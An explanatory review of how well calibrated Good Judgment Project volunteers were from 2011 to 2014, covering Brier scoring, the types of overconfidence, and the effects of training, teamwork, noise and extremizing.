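# Overprecision and Calibration among Good Judgment Project Forecasters

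## How overconfidence was measured, and what was known before 2011

The Good Judgment Project was a forecasting study in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro or who would win an election in Taiwan. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley ran the study, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, paid for it. Every question the researchers scored had a definite answer, usually within a year, so they could compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

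In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) used the forecasts from 2011 to 2014 to test whether the volunteers were as accurate as they were confident. The volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only two or three percentage points. Whether that is a good result depends on what the points measure and how other people had done before.

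### Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

A forecaster's confidence is the probability she gives to the outcome she thinks most likely. If she gives a government a 30% chance of surviving the year, her confidence is 70%, the probability she gives to its fall. Her hit rate is the share of her forecasts in which the outcome she thought most likely occurred. Overconfidence is average confidence minus hit rate, in percentage points, and a negative figure means underconfidence.

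Suppose she answers twenty yes-or-no questions, with these (invented) results:

| Confidence | Forecasts | Correct | Hit rate | Confidence minus hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | +10 points |
| 75% (average) | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0 points |

A forecaster might be right 70% of the time when she says 60%, and 80% of the time when she says 90%. If she uses the two numbers equally often, her measured overconfidence is zero because the errors cancel in the average, even though each number is off by 10 percentage points.

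A calibration curve shows them separately. It plots the hit rate at each level of confidence, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. This forecaster's curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Researchers summarize the curve with the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between hit rate and confidence, weighted by the number of forecasts at each level, and hers is 10 points.

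Forecasters use many different probabilities, so researchers group similar ones into bins before drawing the curve. On a question with five possible answers, confidence in the favourite can be as low as 20%. When a forecaster split her probability evenly between two favourites, Moore and colleagues counted half a hit if either came true.

Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Moore and colleagues describe a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days, on average, who puts the chance of rain at 50% every morning. He is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anybody decide whether to carry an umbrella. He lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. The forecaster in the table has a little resolution, since she is right more often when she is more confident, but her accuracy rises by only 10 percentage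 points when her confidence rises by 30.

### The Brier score and its two scales

The project scored its volunteers with the Brier score, which depends on calibration and resolution together. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

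Lower Brier scores are better. The project warned its volunteers about extreme forecasts with the example of an 80% forecast on a two-outcome question where the event fails to happen, which scores (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. A 95% forecast would have scored about 1.80. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Moving from 90% to 99% lowers the score by about 0.02 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.34 if it does not.

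A forecaster gains nothing by moving her forecasts toward 50%, even though bold mistakes are penalized heavily. If she believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

The forecaster in the table averages 0.39. Had she said 70% and 80% where she said 60% and 90%, she would have scored 0.37. Had she said 75% every time, with no resolution, she would have scored 0.375, still better than her actual score. Her miscalibration raised her score by more than her resolution lowered it. Nobody could tell that from the 0.39 alone, so a study of confidence has to report calibration separately.

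Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. The project added the squared errors over all outcomes, so its scores run from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% on two-outcome questions gets 0.5. Many later papers count only the squared error on the event itself. *Brier score*, a page in the documentation of forecast-checking software called scores, gives 1 as the worst possible value. On that scale, the failed 80% forecast scores 0.64 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters (the project's name for its best performers) and equates it with saying 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that does not. Since 0.294 squared is 0.086, this score is on the 0-to-1 scale, and it would be 0.17 on the project's scale. Halving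 or doubling converts between the scales only for two-outcome questions.

### Three things called overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher than one does. Overprecision is being too sure that one's judgment is correct. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer, such as a low and a high figure for the length of the Nile. People's 90% ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

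These errors can occur separately. A student who is far too sure that she failed a quiz is overprecise even though she has underestimated her score.

Researchers cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision when they ask about one answer at a time. In a classic format, people choose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and then state, from 50% to 100%, how likely they are to be right. If their confidence exceeds their hit rate, the same gap shows both that they overestimated how well they are doing and that they put too much trust in what they know. People also cannot be too sure that they picked the wrong answer, because they would switch to the other one. Moore and Healy counted about three quarters of the studies of overestimation as using this format.

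The project's forecasts have this structure too, so calling its two or three points of overconfidence "overprecision" is an interpretation. The label is defensible. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) write in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that overprecision arises when people concentrate too much probability around their favoured answer relative to their accuracy, which describes a forecaster who says 90% and is right 80% of the time. "Overestimation" describes her equally well. Moore and colleagues mostly use the general word "overconfidence", but in the one place they contrast two kinds of it, they write that forecasters "overestimated the probability that their forecasts were correct". To isolate overprecision, a researcher needs people's beliefs about a whole range of values. Soll and colleagues, for instance, had people spread probability over possible commuting times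 in Philadelphia, then checked whether the spread was wide enough.

Overplacement is a separate measure, and on it the volunteers were, if anything, too modest, rating themselves less expert than the other forecasters. Moore and Healy predict that on hard tasks people will overestimate their chances of being right but underrate their standing relative to others. For example, someone who expects to score five out of ten on a quiz may find it very hard and feel that she scored two. That feeling could be wrong, so a sensible estimate of her score lies between the two figures, say three. She knows even less about how everyone else did, so her estimate for them stays closer to five, say four. If everyone actually scored two, a researcher who knows the true scores will record a bias even though she reasoned sensibly, because she overestimated her own score and believed she was below average. On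 an easy quiz, both errors reverse.

### How overconfident people had been

Psychologists had long reported a "hard-easy effect", in which people tend to be overconfident on sets of questions where they get fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that all types of judges will show it almost everywhere. A difference in overconfidence between two studies may therefore be due more to the questions than to the people.

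Moore and colleagues use an average overconfidence of 9 points as their benchmark for earlier research. The figure comes from *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, a review by Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) that is much more sceptical about overconfidence than a reader would expect from that figure. The review covers two-choice general knowledge questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and includes no forecasting.

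The 9-point gap comes from 95 samples in which researchers had chosen the questions by hand or had not explained how they chose them. People in those samples were on average 73% confident and 64% right. In another 35 samples, researchers had first defined a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and then drawn items from it at random. People in these samples were also 73% confident on average, but they were 72% right. Juslin and colleagues think that people who write quizzes are drawn to surprising facts, where a normally reliable hunch gives the wrong answer.

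Critics had replied that the random samples were merely easier. Juslin and colleagues tested this by comparing chosen and random samples of equally hard questions, with 65% correct in each group. Overconfidence was 10 points for the chosen questions and 5 for the random ones. So how questions are selected affects overconfidence even at equal difficulty, though random selection did not eliminate overconfidence on hard questions.

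The reviewers attributed much of the hard-easy effect to measurement artifacts. A person whose true confidence is close to 100% can err only downward when reporting it. Overconfidence is also calculated partly from hit rate, so a sample in which people happen to do badly will look both hard and overconfident. When the reviewers corrected for both problems in data from their own laboratory, the slope relating overconfidence to hit rate shrank from −0.63 to −0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

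The 9-point figure is a rough benchmark for the project. It is probably a fairer comparison than the 1-point figure, because IARPA chose the project's questions to be hard and did not draw them at random. But both figures come from people answering quizzes about settled facts rather than forecasting.

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which ran for about twenty years and was published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, is much more similar to the project. According to Collins's summary, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, experts rated three possible outcomes for each question on a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives the total as 82,361 probability estimates. The experts were wrong about 15% of the events they called impossible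 or nearly so, and about more than a quarter of those they called certain.

Moore and colleagues put the overconfidence of Tetlock's experts at 12 points across all forecasts. It was over 20 points for long-range forecasts in the experts' own fields, and only about 3 for short-range forecasts outside them. Because these two groups of forecasts differ in both time horizon and field, comparing them cannot show how much expertise contributed to the overconfidence. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said the major finding was that experts were "pretty seriously overconfident". *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses his data, objects that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The 3-point figure supports this objection, since it shows that political forecasters' confidence had already come close to matching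 their accuracy under some conditions.

### What the experts had lacked

Moore and colleagues note that nobody rewarded the experts for accuracy or trained them to use a probability scale. The experts also had little practice and, perhaps most important, did not get prompt and unambiguous feedback. Laboratory research had found that rewards, training, practice and feedback can each reduce overconfidence, though mostly within an experimental session.

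The best-known attempt at training was Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980). In their first experiment, people made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Moore and colleagues add that the benefits in this line of research faded with time.

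*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that a person who learns how all her earlier forecasts turned out before making the next one should always expect to be well calibrated. Without this feedback, she can expect it only if she regards the events as independent of one another. World events are often related, so someone who misjudges the euro crisis may get a dozen questions wrong for the same reason, with no cause to change her mind until the answers arrive. The paper also suggests that efforts to teach calibration may be misplaced.

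Weather forecasters were the standard example of well-calibrated forecasters. Unlike Tetlock's experts, they have constant practice, a clear standard of accuracy, and feedback the next day. Politics offers little of that on its own. The few long-term studies of confidence had sampled people sporadically and collected relatively few judgments, so in 2011 it was still unclear whether political forecasters would do as well under similar conditions.

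## The 2011 to 2014 tournament and how well calibrated its forecasters were

IARPA created similar conditions for political forecasting, though its aim was better intelligence analysis. The agency explained in its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), that analysts often have to forecast significant events with little quantitative data and generally rely on the judgment of individuals or small groups. It wanted better ways to collect probabilities from many people and combine them. IARPA's web page for the program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, lists five main contractors, including the University of California, Berkeley, for the Good Judgment Project.

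Each of the five groups recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA a combined forecast on every open question every day. IARPA measured the accuracy of these forecasts with the Brier score. After two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the other four groups. Moore and colleagues studied the individual forecasts that went into the project's combined ones.

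### Volunteers, questions and scoring

Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three forecasting years of about nine months each. The project collected many more, and the archive IARPA (2017) made public holds millions of forecasts from four years. Moore and colleagues left out several groups, including a prediction market, where people traded instead of stating probabilities. They also left out the superforecasters, the project's best performers, in the second and third years, so their results describe the remaining volunteers.

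The rest were still an unusual group. The project recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and they had to complete about two hours of tests and exercises before they could start. Their median age was 35, 83% were men, 78% were US citizens and 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for each of the next two, with a $100 bonus for returning. To qualify, they had to stay for the full year and make at least 25 forecasts (30, according to the paper's supplement). The payment did not depend on accuracy, and it came to a dollar or two an hour, since most spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

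IARPA wrote the 344 questions, which are all listed in the supplement to Moore, Swift and colleagues' *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. They included whether Italy would default on its debt by the end of 2011, who would be the next pope, and how many countries would ban WhatsApp. Of these questions, 227 had two possible outcomes, 45 had more, and 72 were conditional. For example, one conditional question asked volunteers how likely North Korea was to test another nuclear device if a United Nations committee added names to a sanctions list, and how likely it was to do so if the committee did not. The project scored only the forecast for the condition that came about.

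New questions appeared in batches of four or five about once a week and stayed open for 114 days on average, though one lasted a single day and another 549. IARPA wanted difficult questions and considered an event too easy if its probability seemed to be below 10% or above 90%.

The entry form required volunteers to give a probability for every possible outcome, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. This made them consider the alternatives, which matters because people who think about only one outcome tend to exaggerate its chances. Volunteers could change a forecast at any time, and it stood until they did. A volunteer's score on a question was the average of her daily Brier scores, so an out-of-date forecast hurt her score every day she left it unchanged.

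The project published the first scores after ten questions had closed and updated them each time another closed. Leaderboards ranked volunteers by user name. Volunteers who skipped a question received the median score of the others in their group or team, so it made sense to skip a question if they expected to do worse than most. The average volunteer answered 65 questions. Moore and colleagues excluded the median scores given for skipped questions, so their results cover only the questions volunteers chose to answer.

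### The overall gap

On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. Moore and colleagues give the figure as 3% in their abstract and do not explain the difference. Weighting the four experimental groups equally gives about 2.5 points, which does not match the abstract either.

In the earlier hand-picked quizzes that produced the 9-point benchmark, people were 73% confident and right 64% of the time, almost exactly as often as the project's volunteers. The volunteers' smaller gap between confidence and accuracy therefore cannot come from a higher hit rate. The comparison is imperfect because some of the project's questions had three to five possible outcomes and the quiz questions had two.

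The volunteers' calibration curve stays close to the diagonal over most of its length, so the small average gap is not the result of large errors canceling out, at least for the group as a whole. Their forecasts ranged from near-ignorance to complete certainty, and individual volunteers gave different probabilities for different questions, so the gap is not small merely because they forecast 65% every time.

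Individuals varied much more, with a standard deviation in overconfidence of roughly 10 points, so many volunteers were underconfident and many others were overconfident by 10 points or more. Some of this variation is luck, since someone who answers 65 questions with a 63% chance of being right on each will often finish six points above or below 63%.

### Forecasts of certainty

The calibration curve departs from the diagonal at the highest confidence levels, where volunteers were overconfident. They said they were 100% certain in 7.8% of all forecasts, and were right in 84% of these. When they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. In all four experimental groups, forecasts made with complete certainty were wrong more often than slightly less confident ones.

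These forecasts account for more than half of the overall gap of 2.1 points. They made up 7.8% of all forecasts and were 16 points overconfident, so they contributed about 1.2 points. The other forecasts were overconfident by about 0.9 points on average. This calculation assumes that the 2.1 points and the 7.8% both count every forecast equally. If the 2.1 is an average over people, occasional forecasters weigh more in it and the true share could be different.

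Certainty was least reliable early in a question's life. Moore and colleagues compare making such a forecast to swinging for a home run in baseball and risking a strikeout. Nearly certain forecasts could also be wrong late, as they were on a question about whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. According to the project's training material, which Moore and colleagues reproduce, a sensible forecaster might have started at 20% and come down to perhaps 4% by the last few weeks if nothing happened. Many of the best forecasters did roughly this. Then a Chinese fishing captain stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, in an incident unrelated to China's territorial claims. The project advised caution whenever an impulsive act by someone of low rank could decide the question.

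The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to claim certainty. On a two-outcome question, moving from 90% to 100% improves the score by 0.02 if the forecast is right and worsens it by 0.38 if it is wrong. If p is the chance of being right, the move to 100% pays only when

0.02p > 0.38(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 95%. The volunteers who said 100% were right 84% of the time. At that rate, on two-outcome questions, they would have scored 0.32 on average, and saying 90% would have given them 0.28.

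One result in the supplement seems to point the other way. On 73 two-outcome questions from the second year, with superforecasters included, people did better when they gave only 0% or 100% on a question. Their average Brier score was 0.33 in those cases and 0.38 in all others (lower is better).

They did better because they chose when to be certain. Volunteers tended to forecast 0% or 100% near the end of a question, when the answer was clearer, and they scored better on the questions where they did this than on their other questions. They would still have scored better by being less sure. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores either 0 or 2, so an average of 0.33 means that these people were wrong about one time in six, if few of them switched from one extreme to the other. If they had said 90% instead, they would have averaged about 0.28. The always-certain people who forecast more than once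 on a question did much better, averaging 0.19 against 0.32 for others who forecast more than once. Even they would have scored slightly better with 90%, at about 0.17.

### Change over time

In the first month of the tournament, the volunteers were 59.0% confident and right 57.0% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time. The questions also changed over those three years, so these figures don't necessarily show that the volunteers learned. About fifty of the questions in the supplement's list closed between 30 April and 9 May 2014, so many forecasts in the final month were about events only days or weeks away.

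Moore and colleagues followed the forecasts on each question from its opening to its close. Confidence and hit rate rose together, with confidence slightly higher throughout. They rose partly because forecasters had more news to go on and partly because less time remained for events to occur. If the question is whether a prime minister will lose office before 1 April and he is still in office on 25 March, "no" has become a fairly safe answer.

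At any given level of confidence, forecasts were right more often late in a question's life than early, so a 90% forecast deserved less trust in the first week than in the last. The average gap between confidence and accuracy persisted, perhaps because late forecasts were more often in the high range, where people were most overconfident.

Moore and colleagues measured time as a percentage of how long each question actually stayed open, but nobody could know that length in advance. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. It opened on 8 November 2011 and closed on 12 November, when he resigned. After three days, 75% of the question's time had passed, but the volunteers were still forecasting for a period of seven weeks. The supplement repeats the analysis using days since opening and days until closing, but nobody could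 know the number of days until an early closing either.

More years in the tournament did not make people better calibrated. Volunteers with one, two and three years of experience had similar calibration curves, and the differences were not statistically significant. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of experience, because the study excludes superforecasters, the most successful forecasters, from the second year on.

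Moore and colleagues contradict themselves about whether calibration improved within a single year, and they don't explain the discrepancy. In their results, they write that calibration "increased from the beginning of a tournament year to the end". In their discussion of limitations, they reason that calibration should have improved over the year if feedback and experience were essential, but write that "we find no evidence for such improvement in our data".

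According to the dates in the supplement, only nine of the listed questions had closed by the end of September 2011, eight of them on the last two days of the month. The project published its first scores after ten closings, so the volunteers had seen no tournament scores during their first month, when their gap was only 2.0 points. Feedback from the tournament cannot have produced that small gap, though knowing that scores were coming might have.

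### Self-rated expertise

With each forecast, volunteers rated their expertise on the question from 1 to 5. These ratings had no strong relationship with hit rate, calibration or Brier score in any of the three years, although the project worded the expertise question differently each year. In the second year, people who gave themselves a 5 seemed to make more of the 0% and 100% forecasts than people at any other level.

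Under the second year's wording, the volunteers also underrated themselves. The project asked them which fifth they belonged to, from the least to the most expert, among everyone answering the same question. Correct judgments would have averaged 3, but the actual average was 2.44.

The forecasters could tell how likely they were to be right, but not how expert they were. Moore and colleagues suggest that this is because the two judgments use different comparisons. As a question develops, a volunteer can compare what she knows now with what she knew a month ago and raise her confidence accordingly, but to rate her expertise she has to guess what thousands of strangers know. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is speculation, but it fits both results.

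### The comparison with weather forecasters

Moore and colleagues write that their volunteers' calibration was similar to that of meteorologists, and they support this with Brier scores. The meteorologists averaged 0.13 when forecasting whether it would rain the next day, and the volunteers averaged 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day.

The volunteers' and meteorologists' scores are probably on different scales. The project's scale runs from 0 to 2, but researchers who study rain forecasts often use a 0-to-1 scale, as Bickel and Kim (2008) do. Moore and colleagues do not state which scale the meteorologists' 0.13 is on, but it comes from work by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who used a 0-to-1 scale in another study from the same year. If the 0.13 is also on that scale, it equals 0.26 on the project's, and the volunteers' last-week score was almost twice as good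 as the meteorologists'.

But a better Brier score would not show that the volunteers were better calibrated, or even better forecasters. Murphy and Winkler (1977) warn in *Experimental Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts for a Forecast Area* that scores for different places are hard to compare because they depend on how often it rains. Where it rains one day in ten, someone with no skill who says 10% every day scores 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, which beats 0.13. The volunteers had a similar advantage in the last week of a question, when many answers were nearly settled.

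A better method is to compare stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Murphy and Winkler report both for nine forecasters in Rapid City, South Dakota, in the summer of 1974. Over 222 twelve-hour periods, the forecasters put the average chance of rain across the area at 11.9%, and rain fell at the average gauge in 12.2% of the periods. The match was much worse at some gauges, such as Hill City, in the mountains west of the city, where they gave rain an average chance of 17% and it fell 11% of the time. Like the project's volunteers, they were very close on average but several points off in particular cases.

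## What training and teamwork changed, and how the explanation shifted

The volunteers' overall gap of about two points is an average over four groups. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, and to take an hour of online training or none. People who worked alone without training were overconfident by about four points, while those who worked in a team and had training were overconfident by less than one.

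### The training and the teams

Volunteers took the training before making any forecasts. The second year's version, which Moore and colleagues reproduce in their supplement, covers five habits under the acronym CHAMP: comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases.

Comparison classes come first. A volunteer who knows nothing about Saudi Arabia should not say 50% when the question is whether the House of Saud will still rule next March. She can easily learn that the family has ruled for 80 years, and perhaps 90% of autocracies that old survive another year. Then she adjusts for the particular case, in which the king is ill. Suppose she gives him a 25% chance of dying before March, and the regime a 20% chance of collapse if he dies and 10% if he lives. The chance of collapse is

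0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5%

so the king's illness lowers her forecast of survival only from 90% to 87.5%.

The advice on averaging is just as mechanical. If one school of thought implies a 30% to 60% chance of an Iranian nuclear test and another implies 1% to 20%, the forecaster should average the midpoints of the two ranges, which gives about 27.5%. The section on biases warns against wishful thinking and bold guesses, but also against being too cautious.

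At the end, volunteers took a quiz of 30 true-or-false statements. They gave their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%, and then learned how overconfident or underconfident they had been. Several statements invite a wrong answer, such as the claim that Portland is the capital of Oregon (it is Salem), so many people probably learned from the feedback that they were overconfident. One round of such feedback may be enough, as it nearly was in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments.

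The benefit of training lasted through the nine-month forecasting year, which surprised Moore and colleagues because the effects of earlier training had worn off. But the hour of training may not fully explain this, because volunteers could reopen the material whenever they liked, and the project promised periodic reminders because it expected the lessons to fade.

Teams had about 15 members according to the paper, and 25 at the start of the year according to the supplement. Members knew each other by user name and never met. They could see one another's forecasts and post comments. The project urged them to give reasons, look for good evidence and challenge forecasts they disagreed with. They did not have to agree on a number.

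Earlier research gave reason to expect that teams would worsen overconfidence, since groups often suppress dissent and follow their most confident member. Moore and colleagues speculate that their teams avoided this because the members were strangers whose only purpose was accuracy and who didn't need to get along.

### What each one changed

Moore and colleagues report these averages, in percentages and percentage points:

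| Group | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9 | 60.7 | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5 | 61.5 | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8 | 62.9 | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3 | 63.6 | 0.7 |

Training significantly reduced overconfidence among people working alone. People with both training and a team were also significantly less overconfident than people with neither. The other differences in overconfidence were not significant, including the drop from 4.3 to 2.8 points when untrained people joined teams and the drop from 2.8 to 0.7 when team members got training. The evidence that teams improved calibration is weaker than the evidence for training, although Moore and colleagues describe teams as better calibrated.

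The untrained teams are also harder to compare with the other groups because, according to the supplement, the project had none in the third year. Their figures come from the first two years, while the other groups' figures come from all three, so the questions partly differ.

Training and teamwork also improved calibration in different ways. Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised the hit rate by 0.8, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. Untrained people in teams were slightly more confident than untrained people working alone, by 0.9 points, but their hit rate was higher by a larger margin, 2.2 points.

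Overconfidence also varied less among individuals in the trained teams. Its standard deviation was 7.3 points, compared with 12.5 in the untrained teams and between 9 and 10 among people working alone. So the trained teams' average of 0.7 came with fewer large individual errors than the other groups' averages did.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tracked the effect of training on people working alone through a fourth year. Trained people had better Brier scores than untrained people every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%, though the abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%. In the second year, trained people averaged 0.34 and untrained people 0.39. Taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve scores. People who updated their forecasts more often did have better scores in the first three years, and more frequent updating seems to explain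 part of the benefit of training in the first and third years.

It is less clear which lessons mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Their scores were best when they ticked comparison classes and worst when they ticked post-mortems, probably because people conduct post-mortems after mistakes, as Chang and colleagues point out. Similarly, people may use comparison classes when a good one is easy to find, so the best scores may not be due to the principle itself.

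The first year offers better evidence because the project also randomly assigned some forecasters to a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. This course improved Brier scores by 11%, as much as the probability training did, but Moore and colleagues found that it had no effect on calibration or overconfidence. So a better Brier score after training does not show that people have become less overconfident.

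### From bias to noise

The project's researchers designed the training to correct biases. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, who included two of the project's leaders, reanalyzed the forecasts in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) and concluded that the training had mostly done something else.

Their model starts from a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of all the evidence for and against an event, which happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster has her own reading of the evidence, Z, and three numbers describe how it relates to the truth:

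- Bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- Information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Bias is positive if a forecaster tends to overrate the event's chances. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means she knows everything relevant. Noise is variation in her forecasts that is unrelated to what happens. Satopää and colleagues assume she is unaware of her bias and noise, since otherwise she would correct for them.

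They explain noise with a game in which a forecaster predicts whether two fair coins will both land heads. He hears the results of two tosses and assumes they are the two he is predicting, but one of them is irrelevant. If he hears two heads he says 100%, and otherwise he says 0%. He is always certain but is right only 75% of the time.

This forecaster has no bias. His forecasts average 25%, which is the true chance of two heads, and he is too high as often as he is too low. If he had heard only the relevant toss, he would have said 0% after tails and 50% after heads. His average confidence and his hit rate would both have been 75%, counting a 50–50 forecast as half a hit. The irrelevant toss leaves his hit rate unchanged, but it adds 25 points of overconfidence and doubles his Brier score, from 0.25 to 0.50 on the project's scale.

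So a person can become badly overconfident just by mistaking something meaningless for a clue, even without wanting to look clever or leaning toward one answer. Satopää and colleagues credit the general point to Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, who showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994) that adding random error to well-calibrated forecasts makes them too extreme. Noise can also leave forecasts too close to 50%, if the irrelevant clues tend to point the opposite way from the real ones.

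For the project's data, Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and took each person's forecast 30 days before the answer. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Their estimates, before and after each change, are:

| Change | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 |
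| Training team members | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.51 |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 1.07 → 0.74 |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 |

Each row compares two groups on the same questions, which avoids the problem of the missing third-year teams. The rows cover different sets of questions, so a group's figures can differ between rows.

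All these groups overestimated the chance of change, and training barely altered that. Among people working alone, training improved the Brier score by 6.2% through less noise and 0.8% through less bias, but not at all through better information. Teamwork helped more than training did, improving trained people's scores by 8.1% through less noise, 6.0% through less bias and 3.8% through better information.

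The finding about training is easy to misread because "bias" here means only a tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Satopää and colleagues deliberately count overconfidence as noise, so training that made people less overconfident was bound to show up mostly as a reduction in noise.

The estimated noise need not be random. A forecaster with no noise and information of 0.3 might develop a steady habit of exaggerating, so that every departure of her reading from its average is 1.5 times as large as it should be. The covariance then rises to 0.45 and the variance to 0.675. Under the model, the difference of 0.225 counts as noise, although she is perfectly consistent. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic effects, but consider this implausible as a full explanation because the result held across several treatments and tests. Still,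 we cannot tell from the estimates how much the training made people steadier and how much it reduced their exaggeration.

### Why discussion is more than averaging

If noise is the problem, averaging several people's forecasts helps because their random errors partly cancel, but it cannot combine what those people know.

Suppose two people start at 50% on a question, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Their average forecast is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the two together give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. If the two people talk, each can learn what the other found and move to 84%. If they learn that they read the same article, they should both stay at 70%.

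This is a reason to push averaged forecasts toward 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a second reason. Someone who should say 95% can err upward by only 5 points but downward by many more, so random errors move the average toward 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that no weighted average of differing forecasts makes the best use of the forecasters' information.

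Individual forecasts are too extreme, but their average is not extreme enough. Each person's forecast contains noise that makes it more extreme than her evidence justifies. Averaging removes much of this noise, but the average reflects roughly what a typical member of the crowd knows, which is less than the crowd knows together.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured both effects in the project's data. Taking a simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by losing information and adding bias. A more complicated method designed to combine people's separate information usually did better, but it did worse than one of the simpler averages when nearly everyone in the crowd was on the same team. Teammates have already shared what they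 know, so treating their remaining disagreements as private knowledge adds noise.

The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much people's evidence overlaps, and someone who sees only the forecasts does not know that. In the example, squaring the average odds gives the correct 84% if the evidence is independent, but the average odds are already correct if the evidence is identical. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that analysts can choose the amount freely, so a value that worked on past questions may not work on new ones.

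Sharing evidence would explain why team members were both more confident and more often right, and why their information rose in the reanalysis, but it is probably not the only explanation. Team members could also move toward one another's forecasts, which would reduce noise as averaging does. Satopää and colleagues also suggest that having teammates watch made people more careful.

### Feedback, practice and the professional economists

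Forecasters who received no training and did not work in teams were overconfident by 4.3 points, less than half the 9-point benchmark from earlier research. Training and teamwork cannot explain why they did so well. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback helped, although the volunteers' calibration did not improve with years of experience. Everyone in the tournament received feedback, so testing this idea requires forecasters who did not.

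The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected economists' forecasts of growth, inflation and other figures since 1968. The economists forecast for a living and regularly learn how the economy turned out. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 of the survey's forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% sure, they were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 84% for the project's volunteers.

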